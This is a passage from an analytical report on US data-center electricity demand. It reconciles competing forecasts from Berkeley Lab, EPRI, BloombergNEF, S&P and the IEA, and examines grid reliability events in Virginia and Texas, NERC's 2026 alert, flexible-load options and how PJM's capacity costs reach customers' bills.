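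Blanford and colleagues note that EPRI's range roughly agrees, through 2028, with the previous Berkeley forecast, which used chip and server shipments instead of projects. The newer Berkeley forecast of 649 TWh for 2030 also falls within EPRI's range. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods use such different inputs, but the top of EPRI's range is twice the bottom, so a forecast could easily fall within it.

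EPRI's figures for individual states are less certain than its national total, because a single large campus can change them. If a developer moved one project from Iowa to Nebraska, both states' figures would change but the national total would not. Virginia's data centers would use 39–57% of the state's electricity in 2030, according to the brief, while Marshall reported 41–59% when the study came out. In the Medium scenario, data centers would use more than 20% of the electricity in Oregon, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Wyoming, Arizona and Indiana.

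Blanford and colleagues warn against treating announced capacity as a forecast of near-term peak demand, partly because some campuses can reduce their demand when the grid is short of power.

### What the lists miss

Speculation inflates project lists, but the lists can also omit real projects, because companies often conceal a project until they have bought the land and secured power. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so some data centers that will open in 2029 may not be on any list yet. A forecast for more than about a year ahead has to include an allowance for unannounced projects. The formula above has no such allowance, and past announcements are a poor guide to how large it should be when investment is changing quickly.

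Sites that generate all their own power may never request a grid connection. Utilities do not need to serve these sites unless they later request one, but anyone using grid requests to measure computing capacity would miss them.

Analysts disagree even about how much capacity is under construction, which should be the easiest stage to count. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate reported that up to 11 GW of the world's capacity due that year showed no signs of construction. By its count, about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW expected in the United States that year was being built. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks sites with satellite images, replied that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction.

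SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, and its customers include investors who want to know whether the boom will continue. Still, its objection is specific enough to check, because buildings under construction are visible from above. In *Datacenters 2027*, published in October, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) show images of 40 campuses that they expect to deliver more than 24 GW in 2027. They write that most are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. If they are right, applying a 35% completion rate to those campuses would badly underestimate the capacity delivered.

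Growth has also exceeded some forecasts. In June 2025 the research firm 451 Research predicted that US data centers would need 58 GW of grid power by the end of the year. It later estimated the actual figure at 64.4 GW, 11% more, according to its parent company S&P Global (2026). Speculative projects should have little effect on a forecast made six months ahead, because anything due to open that soon is already under construction. The firm has since raised its forecast for 2030 by more than half. Much of the growth it now predicts depends on projects that are still only planned, so the underestimate for 2025 does not show that the new forecast is more reliable than the old one.

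## Why published totals disagree

Published totals for US data-center electricity use differ widely, even for past years. For 2025, the Berkeley figures imply about 234 TWh, while S&P Global gives 366 TWh. Part of the difference comes from disagreement about how many servers are running and how much power they draw. The rest arises because organizations use "data-center demand" to mean different things.

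### The main totals side by side

Commercial research firms mostly publish capacity figures. BloombergNEF's August 2026 outlook, which Utility Dive summarizes, contains two US forecasts, one based on a list of projects and the other on expected deliveries of AI chips. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives the latest capacity count from 451 Research, an S&P Global subsidiary. S&P Global publishes its energy figures in the *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report*.

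The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in its November 2026 outlook that data centers worldwide will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, double the current level, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the figure to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which starts from governments' existing and announced policies. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's (EIA) 2026 outlook, covered in another Utility Dive article, runs to 2050 and counts only servers.

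| Organization and date | Recent level | Forecast for 2030 | Scope | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | US, with cooling, without cryptocurrency | Chip and server shipments |
| EPRI, 2026 | 177–192 TWh (2024) | 380–790 TWh | US, with cooling | Project lists by state |
| BloombergNEF, August 2026 | 47 GW (end of 2025) | 118 GW | US installed capacity | Project list |
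| BloombergNEF, August 2026 | 47 GW (end of 2025) | about 160 GW | US installed capacity | Expected chip deliveries |
| 451 Research, April 2026 | 64.4 GW (2025) | 183.2 GW | US grid power, with cooling and cryptocurrency | Commercial market monitor |
| 451 Research, earlier forecast | 366 TWh (2025) | 728 TWh | US | Commercial market monitor |
| IEA, November 2026 | about 500 TWh | about 1,000 TWh | World | Energy model |
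| IEA, April 2025 | – | about 430 TWh | US | Model similar to Berkeley's |
| EIA, April 2026 | about 100 TWh (2025) | 818 TWh in 2050, high case | US, servers only | Model of the server stock |

EIA puts its 2025 estimate at 7% of the commercial sector's electricity, which gives the table's 100 TWh if the sector used roughly 1,450 TWh. Adding cooling and conversion losses at Berkeley's average PUE raises this to about 145 TWh. Storage and networking would add more, though hardly enough to reach 234 TWh. The 818 TWh figure comes from a case in which the stock of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050.

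The IEA's forecast of global data-center electricity use has hardly changed, from 945 TWh in April 2025 (Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*) to 950 TWh a year later (IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). By contrast, 451 Research raised its US forecast for 2030 by 56% between June 2025 and April 2026, and BloombergNEF raised its own by 52% between December and August. The IEA has also seen project lists grow quickly, but it expects shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections to restrain construction in the next few years, and sees more room for faster growth after 2030.

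The IEA's forecast for US data centers is also well below Berkeley's. Its figure of 430 TWh in the table is from early 2025, and Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments. More recently, the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projected that US electricity demand would grow by nearly 2% a year, with data centers accounting for about half of the increase. On a base of roughly 4,200 TWh, that is a little over 200 TWh of extra data-center use in five years, about half the increase Berkeley forecasts. If Berkeley's forecast and the IEA's world total were both right, data centers outside the United States would add only about 100 TWh by 2030.

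*Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) projects that electricity use will triple at AI-optimized data centers between 2025 and 2030 and grow by 40% at conventional ones. Combined with the IEA's totals for all data centers, 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030, those rates imply that AI-optimized sites use roughly 170 TWh in 2025 and 510 TWh in 2030. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) gives a projected capacity of around 50 GW for 93 large AI sites. Those sites would use about 310 TWh a year if they ran at 70% of that capacity, which is nearly all of the roughly 340 TWh increase. The IEA's forecast therefore leaves little room for sites not yet announced, unless many of the 93 open late or were already running in 2025.

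### Reconciling the figures for 2025

Adding 22% growth to Berkeley's 192 TWh for 2024 gives 234 TWh for 2025, an average draw of 26.7 GW. S&P's total is 132 TWh higher, at 366 TWh, an average draw of 41.8 GW.

Some of the disagreement comes from cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley excludes and 451 Research includes in its capacity count. The firm's energy figure probably includes mining too, because it appears to come from the June 2025 capacity forecast. The 58 GW in that forecast would use 366 TWh if it ran at 72% of capacity all year, and the firm's two older forecasts for 2030, 117.1 GW and 728 TWh, have almost the same ratio. EIA estimated in early 2024 that miners used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity, or roughly 25 to 90 TWh a year.

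| Step | Low estimate for mining | High estimate for mining |
|---|---|---|
| S&P's figure for 2025 | 366 TWh | 366 TWh |
| Cryptocurrency mining | −25 TWh | −90 TWh |
| Berkeley's figure | −234 TWh | −234 TWh |
| Left to explain | 107 TWh | 42 TWh |
| Use of capacity that would close the gap | 49% | 61% |

Mining therefore accounts for between 19% and 68% of the gap. The last row shows how far S&P's 72% would have to fall for the remaining capacity to use only 234 TWh.

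Whether 72% is too high depends on what the 58 GW measures. If it is the highest demand recorded on the data centers' meters, 72% is reasonable and perhaps low, since Dominion's data centers average about 90% of their peak. If it is closer to the size of their grid connections, Berkeley's 50% is the better assumption.

S&P Global's state figures suggest that its total is closer to the capacity of data centers' grid connections than to their peak demand. It forecasts that Virginia's data centers will need 16.6 GW in 2026, 27.7% more than the year before, which puts 2025 at 13 GW. Dominion expected the data centers it serves to peak at 4.2 GW in 2025, under contracts for 8.9 GW. Other utilities also serve data centers in Virginia, but those data centers would have to draw nearly 9 GW at peak, about twice as much as Dominion's, to make up the difference.

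Texas looks similar. The S&P forecast implies 9.9 GW there in 2025, and BloombergNEF counts 8.9 GW in ERCOT's territory. In March 2026, large loads in ERCOT's territory had approval to switch on a total of 9 GW, but they never drew more than 3.8 GW at once. This comparison is rougher because ERCOT's figure omits smaller data centers and includes some other industries.

The IEA's global estimate also fits the lower US figure better. The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025. Subtracting S&P's US figure, even excluding mining, leaves only 144 to 209 TWh for all other countries, including China. Subtracting Berkeley's leaves 251 TWh, which is closer to the roughly 230 TWh the IEA attributed to those countries in 2024. However, the IEA and Berkeley use similar methods, so they could share errors.

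On balance, Berkeley's 234 TWh is more credible than S&P's 366 TWh. If S&P's 72% utilization rate is right, Berkeley's total is missing 42 to 107 TWh, or 18–46% of that total. This part of the disagreement will remain until someone publishes meter readings. It would grow if S&P applied the same rate to its newer count of 64.4 GW, which would give about 406 TWh.

The capacity figures differ by less. 451 Research's 64.4 GW is 17.4 GW more than BloombergNEF's 47 GW. Neither figure is an average, so the difference between peak and average power doesn't explain the gap. Subtracting cryptocurrency mining, which draws about 3 to 10 GW, leaves a gap of 7 to 14 GW. 451 Research's figure includes cooling and lighting. If BloombergNEF's covers only IT power, applying a peak PUE of 1.2 would add about 9 GW and roughly close the gap. But Utility Dive calls the 47 GW both installed capacity and demand,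 so it is unclear what the figure includes. If it already includes cooling, the remaining gap must have another cause, such as different lists of sites.

BloombergNEF's and Berkeley's figures are consistent. Berkeley's average draw of 26.7 GW is 57% of BloombergNEF's 47 GW, close to the 55% of IT capacity that EPRI's figures imply for 2024. The forecasts for 2030 are also more compatible than they look. Berkeley's 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW, which is 63% of BloombergNEF's 118 GW and 40% of 451 Research's 183 GW. Both percentages are possible under some definition of capacity, so BloombergNEF and 451 Research could be forecasting the same electricity use.

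### When chips outrun sites

BloombergNEF's two forecasts show the effect of method more clearly because one firm applied both methods to the same country. The project-based forecast, its base case, reaches 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. The chip-based forecast is 42 GW (36%) higher in 2030 and 63 GW (44%) higher in 2033, when it reaches 207 GW.

The project-based forecast for 2033 works out to 144 GW (207 GW minus 63 GW), which implies growth of about 9 GW a year from 2030 to 2033 and 25 GW a year from 2033 to 2035. Lists of known projects are less complete beyond the next few years, so the slower growth before 2033 may reflect missing projects more than an expected slowdown.

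The forecast of 42 GW of facility power and IDC's forecast of 19 million chips shipped in 2030 alone can't both come true. At Epoch AI's ratio of 2.1 watts of facility power per watt of accelerators, 42 GW would supply 20 million chips of one kilowatt each. Future chips will draw more than a kilowatt, so 42 GW would supply fewer of them. Companies would not keep buying chips on that scale without the power to run them.

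If the chip forecast is right, the chips will go to sites missing from the project list, such as unannounced campuses and extensions of existing ones. If the project forecast is right, companies will have to buy fewer chips, send more of them abroad or retire old servers sooner to free up power. A chip-based forecast can also overstate demand by assuming that every chip runs near its rated power.

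The firm's analysts attribute the uncertainty to the growing size of data centers, the availability of power and how efficiently developers build. A year earlier, they considered a 1 GW project large. Their list now has more than 70 projects of at least that size, some as large as 10 GW. A delay at a few sites can therefore change the national total by more than New York City's peak demand of about 10 GW.

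Before 2030, power is probably a tighter limit than chips, because a chip order takes at most a couple of years to fill and a new transmission line can take much longer. But AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which the IEA expects to remain in short supply at least through the end of 2027.

Installed capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% above BloombergNEF's forecast, which suggests that the project-based forecast for 2030 is somewhat low. The same percentage error in 2030 would add 19 GW to the 118 GW forecast, closing less than half of the gap.

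### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions, usually because they extended a recent trend. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy could need half of the supply within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. In 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that data centers' electricity use could rise from about 61 TWh in 2006 to more than 100 TWh in 2011. Koomey later estimated that their use grew by only about 36% from 2005 to 2010.

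A recession helped slow the growth of data centers' electricity use, but companies had also learned to run several virtual machines on one server and to cool their buildings with less power. In a 2020 article in *Science*, Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated that the computing work done in the world's data centers grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by about 6%. Koomey and Masanet have since argued that forecasters go wrong when they assume that electricity use rises in step with data traffic, rely on outdated efficiency figures or project a short burst of growth many years ahead.

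Berkeley Lab, by contrast, underestimated growth. In 2016 it forecast that US data centers would use 73 TWh in 2020, only slightly more than the 70 TWh it estimated for 2014. Its later estimates put use at 76 TWh in 2018. By then, companies were installing AI accelerators and had already made many of the easy efficiency gains.

AI use has so far grown faster than efficiency gains can offset. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. One reason is that newer uses, such as video generation and AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text generation. Past forecasting failures are a good reason to distrust forecasts for 2035, but they do not show that demand is about to level off.

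More recent forecasts of electricity use have held up fairly well. In December 2024, Berkeley Lab forecast that data centers would use 6.7–12.0% of US electricity in 2028. Smith and colleagues now expect them to use 464 TWh that year, in the middle of the lab's range, although their estimate for 2024 is at the low end of what the lab had projected. The IEA reports that data centers' electricity use worldwide grew 17% in 2025, matching its projection.

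Recent capacity forecasts were too low. 451 Research's count for 2025 was 11% above its forecast of 58 GW, and BloombergNEF's 16% error implies that it had expected about 40.5 GW. BloombergNEF's largest regional error was in Texas, where ERCOT's territory had 8.9 GW against a forecast of 7.4 GW.

All these organizations judge their forecasts against their own later estimates. Still, it makes sense that capacity exceeded forecasts while electricity use did not, because new data centers take years to fill.

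### How to read a new figure

A few checks catch most of the errors that arise when people compare totals:

1. Divide terawatt-hours by 8.76 to get average gigawatts before comparing an energy figure with a capacity.
2. Find out what the gigawatts measure. If a source's average power comes to less than 40% or more than 80% of its stated capacity, it has probably mixed definitions or years.
3. Look for cryptocurrency mining, cooling and on-site power plants in the description of the scope. Mining alone can change a US total for 2025 by up to 90 TWh.
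4. Check whether a figure for a past year is an estimate or an old forecast. Check also whether it describes the end of the year or the whole year. With growth of 25% a year, capacity in December is about 11% above the year's average.
5. Ask where the data came from before treating two similar totals as confirmation of each other. Several models rely on the same few sources of shipment data.
6. For dates more than about two years ahead, use the range and look up the previous edition. A forecast that rose by half in less than a year can move as far again.

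## How concentrated demand affects grid reliability

Data centers use 4–5% of the electricity in the United States but more than 25% in Virginia, according to EPRI (2026). Most of the strain on the grid does not show in the national figure, because power plants, transmission lines and substations serve particular places. Spare generating capacity in Texas, for example, cannot relieve a heavily loaded substation outside Washington, DC.

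### Where the demand is

According to Blanford and colleagues, Virginia is the only state where data centers already use more than 20% of the electricity, and their share there could roughly double by 2030. Virginia's commercial customers bought nearly 30 TWh more of electricity in 2025 than in 2019, and EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* attributes the increase largely to data centers.

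Much of this demand comes from two clusters near Washington. Demand peaks at 4,248 MW in the Loudoun County cluster and 2,186 MW in the Prince William County cluster, according to PJM and Dominion slides titled *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). The two peaks may fall at different times, but their sum is about a quarter of the record demand in PJM's Dominion zone, 25,192 MW. The zone includes customers of other utilities, which probably explains why the sum exceeds the 4.2 GW that Dominion forecast for its own data center customers in 2025.

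Ireland is the closest national parallel. Its Central Statistics Office found that data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. By then EirGrid, the grid operator, had largely stopped offering connections to new data centers around Dublin.

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares places like these using a Power Stress Index for 2030. The researchers used a language model to extract six large technology companies' building plans from corporate reports, policy documents and news coverage. They then projected the companies' electricity demand and divided the total in each region by its generating capacity. The researchers treat anything above 0.25 as high stress. The index is close to 0.5 for Ireland, above 0.25 for Oregon, between 0.20 and 0.30 for Virginia and below 0.10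 for Texas.

The index is a rough guide at best. It covers only six companies, and it leaves out the transmission lines that bring Virginia much of its electricity. It also doesn't measure how data centers respond to disturbances. Texas scores well even though short circuits there have repeatedly caused large loads to drop off the grid.

### Too little new supply

Developers can finish a data center in a few years, while power plants, transmission lines and substations often take much longer. EPRI expects total US electricity demand to grow by 2–3.6% a year, up from 0.8% a year between 2019 and 2024.

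PJM's last two capacity auctions fell short of its reliability requirement. The latest, whose results PJM announced in July 2026, covers the year beginning in June 2028. PJM secured 149,182 MW, 6,831 MW less than it needed. That total includes 10,864 MW from areas that arrange their own supply (PJM, 2026). The previous auction fell about 6,500 MW short. Before that, PJM had never missed the requirement for its whole territory.

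PJM's capacity requirement grew by 3,613 MW in a year, partly because of data centers. Only 525 MW of the supply came from new or upgraded plants, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. A cap held down the auction price, but PJM would have been about 5,550 MW short even if it had bought all 139,595 MW that suppliers offered.

The shortfall makes shortages more likely in 2028, but it does not mean that PJM expects blackouts. The requirement is the supply PJM needs to keep shortages to an average of one every ten years. PJM would still have a reserve margin of 14.7% above its forecast peak, against a target of 20.6%. It would run short only if demand was very high while many plants were out of service. PJM could then import power, call on customers who are paid to reduce their use, and lower the voltage slightly. As a last resort,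 utilities would cut off one area after another for short periods to protect the rest of the grid. PJM (2026) lists five alerts about possible shortages in its operations summary for July 2026, but an alert is only an early step in this process.

Data centers also shift the risk toward winter. They run day and night in every season, which brings the winter peak closer to the summer peak, and severe cold can disable gas plants and their fuel supply. Some areas are more exposed than the regional total suggests. Power Magazine reports that delayed transmission projects have reduced how much power Dominion's area and parts of the Mid-Atlantic can import.

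### When data centers drop off the grid

A sudden loss of demand can be as dangerous as a shortage of supply. When lightning or a broken part causes a short circuit, or fault, voltage falls across the surrounding area until circuit breakers isolate the damaged line, usually in less than a tenth of a second. Lights may flicker, but most household appliances keep working. Servers are more sensitive, so a data center immediately switches from grid power to its batteries.

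When a data center moves to backup power during a voltage dip, the grid loses its load as if the site had switched off. With most battery systems, the load returns as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites use a spinning flywheel that keeps the power on while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand. Other sites count voltage dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, move to backup power until someone reconnects them.

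These counters caused most of the load loss in Northern Virginia on July 10, 2024, according to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Breakers automatically switch a line back on after a fault because many faults are temporary. This fault was permanent, and the repeated attempts produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted at most 66 milliseconds and cut voltage to 25–40% of normal. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of data-center load left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW. The utility's equipment worked correctly and did not disconnect any of this load.

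Power plants cannot reduce their output instantly, so when demand suddenly disappears, the grid has too much power and its frequency rises above the normal 60 hertz (cycles per second). Voltage also rises, because the lines are carrying less power. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause generators to shut down. In 2024 neither reached a dangerous level, but operators had to disconnect capacitors, devices that raise voltage, to bring voltage back to normal.

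A second loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025. A much larger one occurred on July 22, 2026, after a wire pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load lost | about 1,500 MW | about 3,800 MW |
| Largest single drop | 1,260 MW | 2,970 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | hours later | within 30 minutes |

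The 2026 loss came in two stages. Sites drawing 2,970 MW disconnected about 24 seconds after the line opened, following several attempts to switch it back on. That timing would fit sites that disconnect after a set number of voltage dips. The lost demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. Planners therefore cannot assume that only sites affected by the original fault will disconnect. In Dominion's zone, demand fell from 17,448 to 13,579 MW (22%) within about a minute.

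PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes; the rules allow 30. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability, but its staff think the data centers disconnect too early. Wind and solar farms used to have a similar problem, because their owners had set the power electronics to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those settings in 2019.

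The same loss would be more serious in Texas, where the grid is much smaller than the one serving the eastern half of the country. ERCOT has estimated that losing more than about 2.6 GW at once could push frequency too close to the level at which generators shut down. In March 2026, the large loads that ERCOT tracks peaked at a combined 3.8 GW, so about two-thirds of that demand would have to disconnect at once to reach that threshold. A single fault is unlikely to affect sites across the whole state, but the risk grows with each large campus added in the same area.

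Smaller losses are already common on the ERCOT grid. In *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) cite 26 events between January 2023 and September 2025 in which the grid lost more than 100 MW of load after a disturbance. They attribute these to computing sites, mainly cryptocurrency mines. However, ERCOT's slides in a collection of NERC conference presentations (2026) link at least two events in that period to a single industrial customer's motor drives.

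### NERC's alert and the missing standard

Grid planners' studies had failed to predict these losses, according to NERC (2026). On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) describes it as only the third in the organization's 58-year history. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden load reductions and oscillations that leave operators little or no time to react.

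The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies:

1. Collect the data needed to model each data center's electrical behavior.
2. Study which faults could cause a dangerous loss of load.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its settings or switches to a different use.
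4. Test a site before it opens, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10%.
5. Prevent ordinary faults from cutting off data centers.
6. Install devices that record how sites respond to disturbances.
7. Set up direct communication with the people who run them.

Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but they face no penalty for failing to take these actions, which some press reports wrongly called mandatory. The fifth action does not address the problem in Virginia, because it does not count load that customers disconnect themselves. NERC asks grid companies to work with their customers on improvements for those cases "where possible."

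On July 16, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of 2026. According to PJM, those first standards will not specify how large a voltage dip a data center must withstand without disconnecting. NERC expects to add that requirement in 2027. Until then, large sites can keep connecting to the grid without meeting a national minimum for withstanding voltage dips.

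### Fast swings from AI training

Grid operators can usually predict total demand without knowing what any one customer is doing, because millions of appliances switch on and off at different times. Engineers measure this effect with a diversity factor, the sum of customers' individual peaks divided by the peak of their combined demand. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood et al., 2026) gives a range of 1.4 to 3.0 for residential lines. Homes whose individual peaks add up to 100 MW would therefore together peak at 33–71 MW.

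A large training run has almost no such diversity. Thousands of accelerators each work on part of a calculation, pause to exchange results and start the next step together. They also pause when the system saves its progress or recovers from a fault. Mughees and colleagues describe power falling from near maximum to 20–25% within seconds and recovering just as quickly. If one job used all the servers at a 500 MW campus, demand could drop by up to 400 MW. Bashir and colleagues point out that such changes are too fast for the systems that automatically adjust power plants' output.

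Smaller swings in power demand can also do harm if they repeat at a rate that amplifies the grid's own oscillations. Distant groups of generators naturally oscillate against each other in cycles of one to ten seconds, and some AI training makes power demand rise and fall over similar periods. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that AI power swings can "cause physical damage" to grid infrastructure, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

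In the best-documented case of oscillation at a data center, Dominion traced a disturbance of about 14.7 cycles per second to one campus in Northern Virginia. It lasted nearly two hours and began with visible flicker in the voltage at three substations. Mughees and colleagues suspect that the controls in the site's power supplies were interacting with a weak part of the grid, so AI training was probably not the cause. An ordinary data center with similar equipment could cause the same disturbance, and smoothing the power demand of AI training would not prevent it.

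### Does AI make household power worse?

One study has tried to measure whether people near AI data centers get worse electricity. Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons*, used an index of surges, sags, brownouts and outages from the sensor company Whisker Labs. They compared utility areas with AI data centers to areas without them, before and after AI companies released major models. In simplified form, their main model is:

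power quality index = utility effect + month effect + β × (AI data center in the area × after a release) + error

The utility effect removes lasting differences between areas, and the month effect removes changes that affect every area at once, so β measures the extra change in the AI areas after a release. The researchers estimate β at 0.38 on an index that averages 0.52, where higher values mean worse power. They equate this to an average customer going from about one outage a year to between one and a half and two. This result uses data from 71 utilities.

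That is a very large effect, and there are good reasons to doubt that AI models caused all of it. Companies rarely disclose when or where they train a model, so the researchers mostly rely on release dates, and they could verify the training details of only four models. Areas with AI data centers were also gaining new buildings, substations and ordinary servers over the same period. If any of these made power quality worse, the researchers could have mistakenly attributed the change to the models.

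The study's results for nearby fossil-fuel plants raise another doubt. The researchers find higher output two months before a release and attribute it to training. But they also use the months before a release to check that the two groups of areas were following the same trend, so the higher output could equally mean that the areas were already diverging.

The study reports no effect when the analysis is run with random dates and random locations, which makes pure chance an unlikely explanation. The study is reasonable evidence that power quality declined more in areas with AI data centers, but much weaker evidence that particular models were responsible.

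### What flexible data centers could do

A grid needs its full capacity for only a few hours a year. If data centers used less power in those hours, the existing grid could serve many more of them. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how many. They took several years of hourly demand in 22 regions and added a constant new load to each. Whenever the total would have exceeded the region's past seasonal peak, they cut the new load by the excess. The more cutting the new customers accept, the more load fits:

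| Share of the new load's annual energy cut | New load the grids could absorb |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

A cut of 0.5% is equivalent to shutting down completely for 44 hours a year, but the cuts would usually be partial and spread over about 177 hours, with a typical episode lasting about two hours.

The 98 GW is best treated as an upper limit. The calculation assumes that every region can reliably meet its past peak, but PJM is already short of its reserve target for 2028. It also leaves out transmission limits within each region, so spare power in Illinois counts as available in Loudoun County. Although the average episode is short, a cold spell can strain the grid for days.

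Data-center companies would also have to agree to reduce their demand during shortages. Leaving expensive chips idle costs far more than the electricity saved, and a service that answers users' requests cannot postpone them until the evening. In 2025 PJM proposed that new large loads should lose power first in a shortage, but data-center companies objected and it dropped the mandatory version. Its newer plan, Connect and Manage, offers a faster connection to customers who accept cuts when supplies are tight. A 2025 Texas law goes further by requiring new customers of 75 MW or more to let the grid operator reduce their demand in an emergency.

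Early trials suggest that some AI work can be flexible in how much power it uses. Wilson (2026), in *Powering Data Centers*, lists projects in US cities, London and Paris. In the Phoenix trial, software cut the power of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours. That cluster would draw well under a megawatt, so the trial shows that the method works but not that a company would use it across a 1 GW campus.

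Data centers can also cut their demand on the grid by switching to backup power. In July 2026, Virginia's data centers accidentally moved about 3.8 GW off the grid within two minutes. If they could do so on request, with a controlled return, that would cover more than half of PJM's shortfall. Pollution limits restrict how often diesel generators can run, but batteries could cover many of the shorter episodes. A 300 MW campus would need 150 megawatt-hours of storage to cut its demand by a quarter for two hours.

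Flexible schedules don't address voltage dips or split-second swings in demand. To handle dips, data centers need power supplies that can tolerate them and better settings for switching to backup power. Operators can smooth the swings with batteries or by running useless calculations on idle chips, which wastes electricity. Mughees and colleagues note that demand can change faster than the grid upstream can respond, so storage works best if the operator prepares it before a planned change in the workload.

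On-site power plants can in principle help with both supply and power quality. Golden and colleagues found that their power-quality index improved in areas where data centers had their own generation and worsened where they did not. But only 87 of the roughly 12,500 facilities in their inventory had on-site generation, and those sites may differ from the rest in other ways. A site that keeps a grid connection as backup also creates a new risk, because the grid may suddenly have to supply hundreds of additional megawatts if the site's turbines fail.

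## Who pays for the new demand

Data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills by increasing the price of capacity, the price of energy and the cost of shared power lines. They can also lower other customers' rates by paying part of the cost of the existing grid. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the region has spare power. PJM does not have spare power, and it missed its supply target in its last two auctions.

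### From the auction to the bill

PJM's capacity auction pays every power plant it selects in an area the same price. Areas that cannot import enough power can have higher prices than the rest, but the shortage now covers the whole region, so the latest auction set one price everywhere. The companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses pay for the capacity and pass the cost on. In the latest auction, for the year from June 2028, PJM bought 138,318 MW at $325 per megawatt-day:

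138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $16.4 billion

A capacity price of $325 per megawatt-day costs a household that uses 2 kilowatts when regional demand peaks about $20 a month. The cost was less than $2 a month at the main regional price for 2024/2025, $28.92 per megawatt-day, though New Jersey's price that year was nearly twice as high. Utility Dive quotes an energy executive's estimate that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer will rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028.

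Not every customer pays the auction price. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) states that the $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers, because some suppliers own power plants or have signed contracts at other prices. A utility with its own plants pays for capacity but earns much of the money back by selling its own. New Jersey is much more exposed to auction prices because it relies on PJM's markets for its supply. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study by the state's utility regulator, reports that average bills there rose by 17–20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

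### The market monitor's calculation

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much of the capacity cost comes from data centers. It reruns the auction with the power plants' actual offers but without data-center demand in PJM's forecast, then attributes the difference in total cost to data centers.

| Year from June | Main regional price per megawatt-day | Auction total | Attributed to data centers | Share of total |
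|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | – |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) gives the attributions for the first three auctions. Joseph Bowring, the company's president, emailed the latest one to Utility Dive before the full analysis was ready. Over the four auctions, data centers account for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total, or 46%. Some of Monitoring Analytics' percentages are larger because they compare the attributed cost with the total without data centers. For 2026/2027, it reports an 82.1% increase, which is the same $7.3 billion that the table shows as 45% of the full total.

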